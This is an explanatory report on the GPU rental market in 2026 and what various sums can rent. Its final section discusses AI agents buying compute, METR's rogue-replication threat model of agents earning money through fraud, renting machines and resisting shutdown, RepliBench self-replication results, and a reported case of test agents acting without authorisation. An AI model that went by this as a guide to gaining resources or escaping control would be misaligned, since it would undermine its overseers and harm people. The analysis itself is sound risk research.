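Subletting lets small customers use machines that the owner would rent out only in large blocks. But the subtenant depends on a company that may have little experience of running a cloud service. If that company stops paying its own rent, the owner can switch the machines off, even if the subtenant has paid in full. It's sensible to ask for proof that the main contract allows subletting, and to avoid paying months in advance.

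### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

Anthropic's way out of its shortage was a lease of about 325,000 GPUs from SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the terms in May. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a cheaper period in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity online. The full rate works out at

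$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) ≈ $5.27 per GPU-hour.

Anthropic got these machines quickly. It announced the deal on 6 May, and the full fee was due to start after June. This was possible because many of the GPUs were already running and SpaceX was making poor use of them. *从拒绝到加码* (李佳, 2026), an article based on reporting by The Information, says that less than 40 per cent of the GPU capacity at Colossus, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, was in use in 2025. Executives suggested renting out the spare machines that year, but Musk refused because he feared people would stop taking xAI seriously as an AI lab.

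Technical problems seem to have helped change his mind. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips. xAI also had to change its systems so that outside customers could share them without seeing each other's data. A buyer can't count on another large owner having so much unused capacity.

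#### The exit terms

The lease can run for three years, but either side can end it much sooner. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* and found that the terms have changed since May.

| Filing in 2026 | Payment | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, 12 June | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | After the first three months |
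| Anthropic's registration statement, 26 October | About $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, and up to $120.5 billion in all | From January 2027 for one agreement and from March 2027 for the other |

Under the October terms, Anthropic could leave the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. Ninety days' rent at the full rate is about $9.2 billion, less than 8 per cent of the maximum total.

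SpaceX has the same right to leave, so Anthropic could lose machines it still needs. Musk said in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the contract's short term. In June, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that, because of the shortage, it could "easily" rent the capacity to others if Anthropic left.

Large AI companies use deals like this when their longer contracts don't provide enough computing power. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revised filing listed $5.0 billion in short-term computing for one quarter. SpaceX earned about $5.03 billion in the third quarter from its largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. Much of Anthropic's short-term spending may therefore have gone to this one lease.

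#### Did Anthropic return 50,000 H200s?

In late November, several outlets reported that Anthropic was giving up about 50,000 H200s it rented from SpaceX. The articles Parekh cites all rely on a single report that SemiAnalysis sent to its clients on 24 November. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), a Taiwanese news article published three days later, notes that SemiAnalysis had not made the report public and that neither company had confirmed it. Anthropic's reason was unknown.

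Headlines about Anthropic "handing back" chips are misleading, because the claim is that it won't renew its lease on the H200s. Returning them early would suggest that Anthropic already had more chips than it needed. Not renewing is weaker evidence of that, since Anthropic may expect newer chips to replace them.

SpaceX was offering the H200s to new customers from early 2027, but the two agreements in Anthropic's filing allow an exit around the start of April at the earliest. It is unclear whether "early 2027" means April, the H200s come under a separate agreement, or the two companies have agreed on an earlier release.

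Responding to reports that Anthropic might stop renting from SpaceX after mid-2027, Musk said that SpaceX would be happy to have the capacity back but that the opposite might happen (凤凰网, *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租算力*, 2026).

### Supply in November and December 2026

GPUs for delivery in 2027 became easier to find in late 2026. Contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10 per cent in November, the first monthly fall on record for many of these contracts. According to 凤凰网, SemiAnalysis attributes this to new supply rather than weaker demand, and says that real deals are now setting prices again in a market that had almost stopped. It lists three sources of supply:

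- NVIDIA is working with smaller cloud companies to bring more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. At the earlier figure of 480,000 GB300s per gigawatt, that is enough for about 288,000 GPUs.
- SpaceX is building up to three gigawatts and plans to rent some of it out for short terms, without waiting for customers to sign first.
- Data centres are looking for new tenants for about 300 megawatts that overseas customers gave up because of the November export rule. This is less than a third of the gigawatt that General Compute's chief executive had suggested.

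A buyer can now book up to 20,000 GB300s for use from February 2027, at a negotiable price. At the $12 per GPU-hour that SemiAnalysis assumes in its financial model, all 20,000 would cost $175 million a month. A buyer who books in early December would wait about two to three months, compared with 26 to 40 weeks for a new B300 order.

Finding a large number of new chips that are already running is harder. In early December, Musk publicly asked cloud companies for GB300s to run SpaceX's Grok models, so that SpaceX could use all its unrented capacity at Colossus II, its second Memphis data centre, for training. 凤凰网's *马斯克在线急租现成的英伟达GB300算力，专供Grok推理* (2026) reports that he would accept only machines that were already online, with good software and physical security. The request is notable because SpaceX is itself one of the largest sellers of computing power, but it is weak evidence about the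 market as a whole because Musk benefits when people believe computing power is scarce.

The fall in rents for small clusters suggests that machines have become easier for most renters to find since March. But a provider can cut its rates and still have nothing free on a given day.

### What to do when nothing is free

**Checking several regions** improves a customer's chance of finding H100s. If they were available 29 per cent of the time in each region, and the regions were independent, a customer would find them 64 per cent of the time by checking three regions and 81 per cent by checking five. A national shortage affects all regions at once, so the real improvement would be smaller. The customer also needs a quota in each region and has to move the data. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte, copying ten terabytes costs $200. Copying the data in advance saves GPU time but adds the cost of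 storing a second copy.

**Renters can use older or mixed chips.** Jeong and colleagues ran models with 32 and 70 billion parameters on a mixture of L4s, A10Gs and L40Ss. Splitting a model evenly would leave the faster GPUs waiting for the slower ones, so their software, ShuntServe, gives each GPU a share that matches its speed. It can also group several slow GPUs to work as one fast one. ShuntServe did about 31 to 32 per cent more work per dollar on spot machines than on on-demand machines. This saving is useful, but far smaller than spot discounts of up to 90 per cent might suggest.

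However, each user may wait longer for an answer. To generate one token, the GPUs have to read all the model's parameters from memory, and a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 140 gigabytes. Two H100s working together can read 6,700 gigabytes a second, so they can produce at most about 48 tokens a second for one user. An L40S reads 864 gigabytes a second. If four L40S GPUs each hold a quarter of the model and work one after another, the limit is about six tokens a second for one user. The four GPUs can work on several users' answers at once, so this setup is much better for processing many documents overnight than for a live chatbot.

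**Several single-GPU machines in different places** can be easier to find than a full node, but the connections between them limit what they can do. Kong and colleagues studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the machines exchanged only 16.8 megabytes at each step. That takes 1.35 seconds over an ordinary 100-megabit connection, compared with about 10 seconds of computing. Training all 7 billion parameters would mean exchanging about 14 gigabytes at each step, which would take nearly 19 minutes.

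Replacing a lost machine is also slow over such a connection. Sending the saved state of the fine-tuning job to a new machine took 1,152 seconds (about 19 minutes), compared with 0.58 seconds over a fast network. Scattered machines are therefore a poor choice if the sellers often take them back.

A renter can wait for spot machines, which are cheaper than on-demand machines but scarce, and use on-demand machines as a fallback. In a simple example from Kong and colleagues, a job has 20 units of work and five time periods in which to do it, and an on-demand machine costs 1 per unit.

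| Method | Work finished | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-demand only | 20 | 20 |
| Spot whenever possible | 16 | 11.8 |
| Spot, with on-demand when the job falls behind | 20 | 12.4 |
| Perfect forecast of spot supply | 20 | 11.8 |
| Wrong forecast | 20 | 15 |

A customer can get most of the possible saving without any forecast by switching to on-demand machines only when the job falls behind. In the example, on-demand machines are always available, but this was not true in early 2026. In a shortage, a customer with a firm deadline needs a reservation as the fallback.

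Waiting also costs money if people can't work without the GPUs. The full cost of the 64-H100 training job described earlier was about $56,000 on-demand. With a ten-day AWS reservation, it would be about $82,000, including storage and data transfer. If the delay wastes $3,000 a day in salaries, the extra $26,000 would cover about nine days of waiting. A team that expects to get on-demand machines sooner than that is better off waiting, provided it can still reserve an AWS block later if they don't appear.

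## Estimating how much compute a sum buys in a day, a week or a month

Dividing a sum of money by the price of a GPU-hour gives an upper limit on the GPU-hours a renter can get. The real amount is often much smaller because providers cap what one customer may run or have too few machines free, so a useful estimate has to account for both limits.

### The method

1. Divide the sum by a price per GPU-hour, and note the date of the price and the form of rental.
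2. Divide the GPU-hours by the hours in the period (24 for a day, 168 for a week, 730 for a month). This gives the number of GPUs that would have to run the whole time.
3. Find the account limit, which is the most GPUs a provider will let this customer run at once.
4. Find the product limit, which is the largest rental the provider offers for that period.
5. Estimate how many suitable machines are free.

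The answer is the smallest of the results:

GPUs = min(sum ÷ (price × hours), account limit, product limit, free machines).

A customer who can use scattered machines can add up the limits of several providers, but one who needs a cluster can only use the best single offer.

The examples below use a price of $3.53 per H100-hour, the median advertised on-demand rate that EconoTimes reported for mid-October 2026. The same money would rent 29 per cent more GPUs at $2.74, the rate for completed neocloud rentals, but a customer in a hurry is more likely to pay an advertised price.

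If access is delayed, a buyer needs more GPUs at once to spend the same sum by the same date. At $3.53 per GPU-hour, spending $1 million over a full week takes about 1,690 GPUs. If the provider takes three days to approve the account, only 96 hours remain, and spending the same sum takes about 2,950 GPUs.

### How many machines are free

Nobody publishes a count of free GPUs, so the only way to get one is to start from all the AI chips in the world and narrow it down:

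free GPUs = chips in use × share rented short-term × share of those standing idle.

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, gives the best figures for the total in its newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 12 to 16 million of those were running, assuming chips take three to six months to install.

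An H100-equivalent is a measure of speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Confusingly, the number of physical chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025 was also about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

The stock has grown a lot since then. Jason Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it kept growing at that rate after the end of 2025, between 29 and 38 million H100-equivalents were running in early December 2026. This extrapolation is consistent with JPMorgan's estimate that the industry would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026. The industry would have to sell about 32 million H100-equivalents over the year, or about two per chip, and a B200 counts as about 2.3.

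Renters can't get most of this capacity. NVIDIA's chips made up about two-thirds of it in late 2025, and much of the rest consists of Google's and Amazon's own chips, which need different software. Using the midpoint of 34 million H100-equivalents, NVIDIA's chips account for about 22 million. The largest AI developers and the big internet companies use a great many of these themselves.

Someone who specifically wants H100s has a much smaller pool to rent from. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 3.6 million H100s and H200s shipped by the end of 2024. The number in use now is probably a little higher, because NVIDIA sold more in 2025, though some of the older ones will have failed.

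The share rented short-term is the least certain part of the calculation. It is assumed to be 4 per cent, the share of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue that came from outside committed contracts. Smaller clouds and marketplaces rent out a much larger share by the hour, but companies that use their own chips rent out none. An idle share of 10 per cent is reasonable in an ordinary market, since the telephone formula used earlier gave an estimate of 6 to 17 per cent for a busy provider's free nodes. In a shortage like that of March 2026, even 1 per cent may be too high.

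| Share rented short-term | Free H100s and H200s, shortage | Free H100s and H200s, ordinary market | All free NVIDIA chips in H100-equivalents, shortage | All free NVIDIA chips in H100-equivalents, ordinary market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 360 | 3,600 | 2,200 | 22,000 |
| 4% | 1,440 | 14,400 | 8,800 | 88,000 |
| 10% | 3,600 | 36,000 | 22,000 | 220,000 |

If 4 per cent is the right share, an ordinary market has about 14,400 H100s and H200s free, and renting them all at $3.53 per GPU-hour would cost $37 million a month. In a shortage, $3.7 million a month would rent every free one in the world. Both sums are proportional to the assumed share, so they would halve if it were 2 per cent. Epoch AI's estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, but that matters much less than not knowing how many machines owners rent out by the hour.

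No single buyer can reach all of these machines, because they belong to many providers in many countries, and some stand alone or in pairs. A company that has working accounts with providers holding a quarter of them could rent about 360 in a shortage and 3,600 in an ordinary market.

### Three sums

The table applies the method to late 2026. The low end of each range assumes conditions closer to a shortage, and the high end an ordinary market. The ranges are rough estimates that depend on the assumptions above.

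| Sum and period | GPUs the money would pay for | New customer | Established company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 in a day | 118 | 20 to 60, because of account limits | 80 to 118, depending on which machines are free |
| $1 million in a week | 1,690 | 20 to 500, because of account limits | 360 to 1,690, but at most about 640 in one cluster |
| $100 million in a month | 38,800 | 20 to 1,800, because of account limits and then free machines | 360 to 3,600, because of free machines |

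#### $10,000 in a day

The hyperscalers give new accounts no GPU quota by default, so a new customer has to start with prepaid providers. Runpod's 2025 cap of $80 an hour would allow 22 H100s at $3.53 an hour each. Running them all day would cost about $1,900, less than a fifth of the money. Accounts at two more providers with similar caps would bring the total to about 60 GPUs, but the machines would be in different places.

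One day is also too short for some products. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*, the home page of a small GPU cloud, lists set-up times of about 90 seconds for hourly GPUs and one to three days for a whole physical server.

An established company with enough quota could spend the whole $10,000. If it needs full nodes, it can afford 14, or 112 GPUs. Finding 14 free at once is harder than finding one. For a provider with 100 nodes, the telephone formula implies that a request for 14 fails 36 per cent of the time when 83 nodes are in use on average, and 73 per cent when 90 are.

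The company could instead rent an AWS Capacity Block. At $5.19 per GPU-hour, $10,000 pays for ten nodes, or 80 GPUs, for a day. That is 29 per cent fewer GPUs than it would get on-demand, but they are all in one cluster.

#### $1 million in a week

Runpod's cap would let a new customer spend only $13,440 in a week, or 1.3 per cent of the money. To spend much more, the customer needs a sales team's approval. Lambda, for instance, might approve a cluster within a few days. Its shortest reservation is two weeks. Renting 512 GPUs for that long would cost $953,000 at $5.54 per GPU-hour, the rate for 256 GPUs. That would use nearly all the money, but the customer would get at most half of the GPU-hours within the week.

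How many GPUs an established company can get depends on whether its job needs a cluster. The largest AWS block has 512 GPUs. Google's calendar mode allows 640 per request but needs at least 87 hours' notice, about half the week. A company that can split its work could book three AWS blocks, with 1,144 GPUs in total, for just under $1 million. To get all 1,690, it would have to find cheaper machines elsewhere, and in a shortage it might get only 360.

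The product limits are the most a provider will rent to one customer, which can be far more than it has free. An established company would need to search for available blocks to find out whether it can get 1,144 GPUs from AWS.

#### $100 million in a month

Very few buyers have this much to spend, but a large AI developer spends it quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. Most of that goes on long agreements, and a buyer who wants to start this month can't use the machines those agreements cover.

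No self-service product comes close to 38,800 GPUs. AWS limits each customer to 2,048 GPUs across all Capacity Blocks, which would cost less than $8 million for a month. Even with good access to other providers, an established company could probably rent no more than 3,600 H100s and H200s, or 9 per cent of what the money would pay for. Under the most generous assumptions in the table of free machines, only 36,000 GPUs are free worldwide.

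Newer chips would help, because the pool is larger and each chip does more. At the EconoTimes price of $9.52 an hour for late November, $100 million would rent 14,400 B200s for a month, equivalent to about 32,700 H100s. But that many B200s would also have to be available.

Unlike a new customer with a payment card, a new company with $100 million in cash can pay in advance, and sales teams will want to talk to it. Once approved, it faces the same shortage of machines as an established company but has less of the month left. If approval takes two weeks, it could average at most about 1,800 GPUs over the month.

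Waiting longer increases the compute a buyer can get more than having a better account does. SpaceX was asking roughly $5 an hour for each of its 50,000 H200s, available from early 2027. At that price, $100 million would rent about 27,400 of them for a month, if SpaceX agreed to divide the cluster and rent it for so short a time.

### The same million dollars in August 2024

In August 2024, small blocks of H100 time cost $1 to $2 per GPU-hour at auction. For $1 million, a buyer could have rented about 2,980 GPUs for a week at $2, or about 5,950 at $1. Large clusters still cost at least $2.90 per GPU-hour, so the same sum would have rented at most about 2,050 GPUs for a week.

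The underused clusters that Cheah describes mostly had 64 to 512 GPUs each, so a buyer who wanted 2,980 would have needed six of the largest or 47 of the smallest. An order that large would also have pushed up the auction price.

However, there were probably enough idle GPUs. Epoch AI's figures imply that NVIDIA had shipped nearly 1.5 million H100s and H200s by the end of March 2024, and most of those should have been running by August. If owners offered 4 per cent of them for short-term rental and 20 per cent of those were idle, 11,800 were available. A company that could get a quarter of those would have had about 3,000. An established company could therefore realistically have rented 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs, compared with 360 to 1,690 in late 2026.

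A new customer with a spending cap would have gained less from lower rents than a customer who could spend freely. A cap of $80 an hour allows 40 GPUs at $2 each, compared with 22 at $3.53, and even 40 GPUs is a tiny fraction of what $1 million would pay for.

Renting $100 million worth of GPUs for a month would have been difficult even then. Epoch AI estimates that the world's largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s that August. At the large-cluster price of $2.90 an hour, $100 million would have paid for 47,000 H100s for a month, more than half of that data centre's capacity.

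### What the GPUs could do

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours for the final training of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024. It used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that NVIDIA made for China, which would take just under two months running continuously. The total excludes earlier experiments, so a company starting from nothing would need more.

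For running a model, Llama 3 405B is a convenient yardstick. At 16 bits per parameter it is too big for a node of eight H100s, but at 8 bits it takes up 405 gigabytes, so each node can hold one copy.

| Sum and number of GPUs | GPU-hours | Compared with DeepSeek-V3's final training | Copies of Llama 3 405B running at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 in a day, 112 GPUs | 2,700 | 0.1% | 14 |
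| $1 million in a week, 1,680 GPUs | 282,000 | 10% | 210 |
| $100 million in a month, 3,600 GPUs (the most an established company is likely to get) | 2.6 million | 94% | 450 |
| $100 million in a month, 38,800 GPUs (if money were the only limit) | 28.3 million | about ten times | 4,850 |

An established company that found 3,600 suitable GPUs could do nearly as much computing in a month as DeepSeek did for its final training run, and would spend only about $9 million of the $100 million. But the GPUs would probably be spread over several providers, and the company could repeat the training only if enough of them shared a fast network.

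The largest training runs are far bigger. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour, that is 357 million H100-hours, or $1.3 billion at $3.53 per GPU-hour. Even 38,800 H100s would need about a year. Still, that many would have been a large resource at the end of 2023, when OpenAI had the equivalent of only about 100,000 H100s for all its work.

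Each copy of the model can serve many people at once. After loading Llama 3 405B at 8 bits, a node has 235 gigabytes of memory left. The model stores about half a megabyte for every token in a conversation, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 4 gigabytes. With some memory set aside for other purposes, one copy can handle about 50 such conversations at once.

To generate the next token for all 50 conversations, the node has to read the parameters and the stored conversations, about 611 gigabytes in total. Its eight GPUs can together read 26,800 gigabytes a second, so each user gets at most about 44 tokens a second, and less in practice. At 50 conversations per copy, the 14 copies in the $10,000 case could serve about 700 conversations at once for a day, and the 210 copies in the $1 million case could serve about 10,500 for a week. More people than that could share the service,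 because many users read or type between answers.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to treat a list price as an offer. Someone who uses the $3.53 median to arrive at 38,800 GPUs assumes that price applies to an order larger than most providers' entire stock. A written quote with a quantity, a start date and an expiry date is much better evidence of what a sum will buy.

Another mistake is to count scattered GPUs as a cluster. Four AWS blocks of 512 GPUs each add up to 2,048, the same number DeepSeek used, but AWS promises to place machines close together only within each block. A team that wants to train one large model on all four needs to ask AWS about the network between them.

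Marketplaces make it easy to count the same machine twice. An owner may list a machine on several sites, and a reseller may advertise capacity that also appears on the owner's page. Ten sites that each show 50 free H100s may have far fewer than 500 between them.

People also mix up physical chips and H100-equivalents. The $100 million that would pay for 38,800 H100s would pay for only 14,400 B200s at the late-November price. That is nearly two-thirds fewer chips, but only about 16 per cent less computing power measured by 8-bit speed. It is also a mistake to assume that 38,800 GPUs must be easy to find because they are only about 0.1 per cent of the world's 34 million H100-equivalents, since the available supply depends on how many GPUs their owners are willing to rent out this month.

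Short rentals need a larger allowance for wasted time. If a team spends ten hours installing and testing software on its rented GPUs, it loses 42 per cent of a one-day rental but only 6 per cent of a week and 1.4 per cent of a month. In the $10,000 case, renting 112 GPUs for a day would provide about 1,570 useful GPU-hours instead of 2,700. The team can avoid most of this loss by doing the setup on a single GPU the day before.

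## When the renter is an AI agent

An AI agent can compare GPU prices, start a machine and shut it down without a person typing the commands. In 2026 several companies built services for agents that do this on behalf of a human customer. Writers on AI risk were interested in such purchases much earlier. Computing power helps with almost any goal, so if anyone with money can rent it, a program whose goals nobody intended might rent it too.

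### Why almost any goal gives a reason to seek compute

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully unless its designers take care. A system's "drives" are tendencies it will show unless someone counteracts them. These include tendencies to protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

A program whose only goal is to win at chess chooses whatever action makes winning more likely. With more processors it can examine more positions before each move, so it has a reason to acquire them even though nobody gave it that goal. The same reasoning applies to a program that designs drugs or trades shares. Such programs also have a reason to acquire money, because it buys processors and most other things a plan might need. The easier it is to turn money into compute, the more reason a program that seeks compute has to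 seek money.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use computing power as an example of what AI agents would seek. They find the arguments for this intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to state them mathematically.

Some agents have no reason to seek more compute. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. A more ordinary exception is an agent whose task has a clear end, such as sorting 1,000 invoices. If it can finish in ten minutes on the machine it already has, it gains nothing from 64 H100s. An agent looking for the best possible antenna design can always use more compute, but a GPU-hour is worth renting only if it helps more than anything else the same money could buy. The argument that agents have a reason to seek compute therefore doesn't establish how much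 they would seek.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) criticises Omohundro's paper, which it reads as claiming that for AI systems of the kind that already exist, the goal will always justify the means. Omohundro's argument doesn't require such a strong claim, since designers can counteract a drive. But the criticism does give some reason not to apply the argument directly to today's agents. A language model follows instructions written in ordinary language, and its training may have taught it to keep to a budget or to stop and ask. Experiments are needed to find out whether such an agent seeks compute that nobody told it to get.

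### What an agent needs in order to rent

According to Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts websites and applications, an agent needs an account, a way to pay and an API token before it can put software on a cloud service. An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands that one program can send to another, and the token is a secret key that shows which account a command comes from.

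Renters already use scripts to try one zone after another until a machine is free, and an AI agent with the same key can send the same commands. But the account has to belong to a person or company, because a program isn't a legal person and can't sign a contract or owe a debt.

The table shows what three services offer to agents. Other GPU clouds may offer similar tools.

| Service | What the agent can do | Whose account it uses | How it pays |
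| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runpod | Look up prices and free GPUs; start, manage and stop machines | That of a customer who signs in or supplies a key | From the customer's balance |
| io.net, a GPU marketplace | Look up machines and prices; rent, extend and end rentals | That of a customer who creates a key | From the customer's credit, which the agent can top up |
| Stripe Projects | Open accounts and buy services, such as hosting and databases, from more than 60 companies | That of a signed-in Stripe customer | With a token linked to the customer's payment method |

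Runpod connects agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for letting AI models use outside tools. The first time an agent connects, a browser window opens, and the customer logs in and approves the request. The agent then receives a key for that session. A customer can skip the browser login by supplying a permanent key. Once the agent is connected, according to Runpod's announcement, the customer can ask for a machine in ordinary conversation, and the agent rents it.

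The marketplace io.net went further in its advertising. Its March press release, carried by The Green Sheet as *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), promises GPU rental "without human intervention". The company's *Compute for agents, by agents* (2026) says that signing up, proving one's identity and paying have always required a person at a keyboard, and that the new service removes that need. But io.net's documentation for *Agent Cloud* tells users to start by copying a key from the dashboard of their io.net account, so a person is still involved in the setup, though not in each rental.

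io.net's service differs most from an ordinary one in how it takes payment. If the account has too little credit for a rental, the marketplace replies with a bill stating the amount and where to send it. The agent pays in USDC, a digital currency whose value follows the dollar, and repeats its request. The smallest top-up is $1. This exchange follows x402, one of two payment standards that Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* describes. Both build on "402 Payment Required", a reply that web servers can send when a program requests something that must be paid for.

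When an agent picks a service, the payments company Stripe confirms to the seller who the human user is, and the seller opens an account if that person doesn't have one. Stripe also sends a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number. Cloudflare, which designed the system with Stripe, says the human only has to accept its terms of service.

By default, an agent can spend at most $100 a month with each seller, so an agent that uses three sellers can spend $300. The customer can change the limit. $100 would pay for about 28 hours on one H100 at the October median of $3.53 an hour. CoreWeave, Lambda, Runpod and Vast.ai are not on Stripe's published list of sellers, so for now agents can use this method mostly to buy supporting software for GPU jobs.

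Agents are already common customers for that kind of service. They make 70 per cent of the requests for resources that reach Stripe through its command-line tool, according to Banna in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds a similar change in finance. It covers more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions rather than only read data.

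### METR's threat model

All these services assume that the agent works for its customer. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, consider agents that work for nobody. In their threat model, a step-by-step account of how harm could come about, agents outside human control obtain a copy of a model's parameters, earn money, spend it on compute to run more copies, and keep going when people try to shut them down.

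The authors found no decisive barrier to this on a large scale. They estimated that agents that captured 5 per cent of the market for one kind of online fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They also judged that basic customer checks would probably not stop such agents from getting compute, and that the authorities would have trouble finding all the machines.

At the October rent of $2.74 per GPU-hour, $100 million a year pays for

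$100,000,000 ÷ ($2.74 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 4,200 H100s

running all the time. That is slightly more than an established company could probably have found at short notice in late 2026. An agent with that much income would therefore run into the same shortage of free machines as everyone else. It could get more through term contracts, but it would have to negotiate them with a sales team.

METR published the model in November 2024, when rents were falling and owners were struggling to find renters. In March 2026 the same agents might have had the money but found no GPUs to rent. The estimate of income is even less certain. A newcomer to fraud would face competitors, banks and police, so 5 per cent of the market is a large share to assume.

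### What RepliBench found

The UK AI Security Institute has tested some of the skills that METR's scenario requires. Its RepliBench benchmark has 20 evaluations of whether a model could copy itself to new machines and keep running there. The tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing a financial company's customer checks.

The institute has published results over time for 11 of the 20 evaluations. These cover four stages: obtaining the model's parameters, obtaining compute, copying the model onto that compute, and staying there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

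Obtaining compute was among the easier steps a model would need to take to copy itself. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did best at obtaining compute and money, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

An average of 60 per cent is less impressive for a plan in which every stage has to work. If a model had a 60 per cent chance at each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four only

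0.6⁴ ≈ 13 per cent

of the time. On the other hand, a program can try again. Ten independent attempts at 13 per cent would include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time. In the real world the attempts wouldn't be independent, since a provider that notices one suspicious attempt may block the next.

The RepliBench tasks are also simpler than copying a model across the internet under real conditions, so a perfect score would not prove that a model could do it. It also would not prove that the model would try. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute thought models were unlikely to succeed at copying themselves under real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously.

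These results cover models released up to October 2025 and almost certainly understate what models can do in December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the pace had quickened.

The institute also disclosed that, during one of its own hacking tests in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. This matters for Omohundro's argument because it is evidence that present agents sometimes go beyond what their operators allow, though it isn't evidence that they try to accumulate compute.

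### Growing without owning anything

People who worry about rental point out that an agent needs little to expand. It can't unload a server from a lorry, find a building with enough power or replace a broken fan, but when it rents a machine, the owner's staff do all of that.

Renting also needs far less money at the start than buying. A node of eight H100s costs about $16,000 a month to rent at $2.74 per GPU-hour. If an agent used it to earn $19,200 a month, 20 per cent more than the rent, it would save enough in five months to rent a second node for a month. Saving enough to buy a second node would take more than ten years, because eight H100s would cost $400,000 at the $50,000 per installed H100 that Cheah estimated in 2024. If every new node also earned 20 per cent more than its rent, and the agent spent the whole surplus on renting more, the number of nodes would double about every four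 months.

The 20 per cent is the most important assumption here. Rents depend on what other customers will pay, and many of those customers are companies with experienced staff that also want to profit from the machines. An agent that sold tokens from an open-weight model, for example, would compete with businesses that keep their GPUs busy by pooling requests from thousands of customers.

A 20 per cent margin can also disappear quickly, as it would have in spring 2026, when the B200's rental price more than doubled in about six weeks.

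### A rented machine has a landlord

The opposite view is that rented compute is the easiest kind for others to take away. A provider has an account name and a payment record, decides how many machines the account may run, and can switch them off. Egan and Heim's case for compulsory checks relies on this ability to shut machines down.

Spending limits work even when nobody suspects a problem, but they vary widely. Runpod's 2025 cap for new accounts was $80 an hour, which allowed up to $58,400 a month, compared with Stripe's default of $100 a month. Both limits protect customers from an agent's mistakes and from more serious misbehavior. A prepaid balance does the same if the agent can't refill it.

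Identity checks are of limited use in detecting an AI agent, because they identify only the account holder, who may not be the one sending the commands. The commands look much the same whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent sends them. Automated requests are too common to be a warning sign. A provider also has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time and causes no complaints.

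A provider can disconnect only the machines it controls, and moving a model elsewhere may take only minutes. If an agent already had copies running with three providers, each provider could stop only the copies on its own machines.

Each move to a new provider, however, requires another account, another payment and another available machine, and that provider can refuse. The models also did worst in 2025 at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. This suggests that a provider's power to disconnect was a bigger obstacle to an agent acting alone than renting the GPUs.
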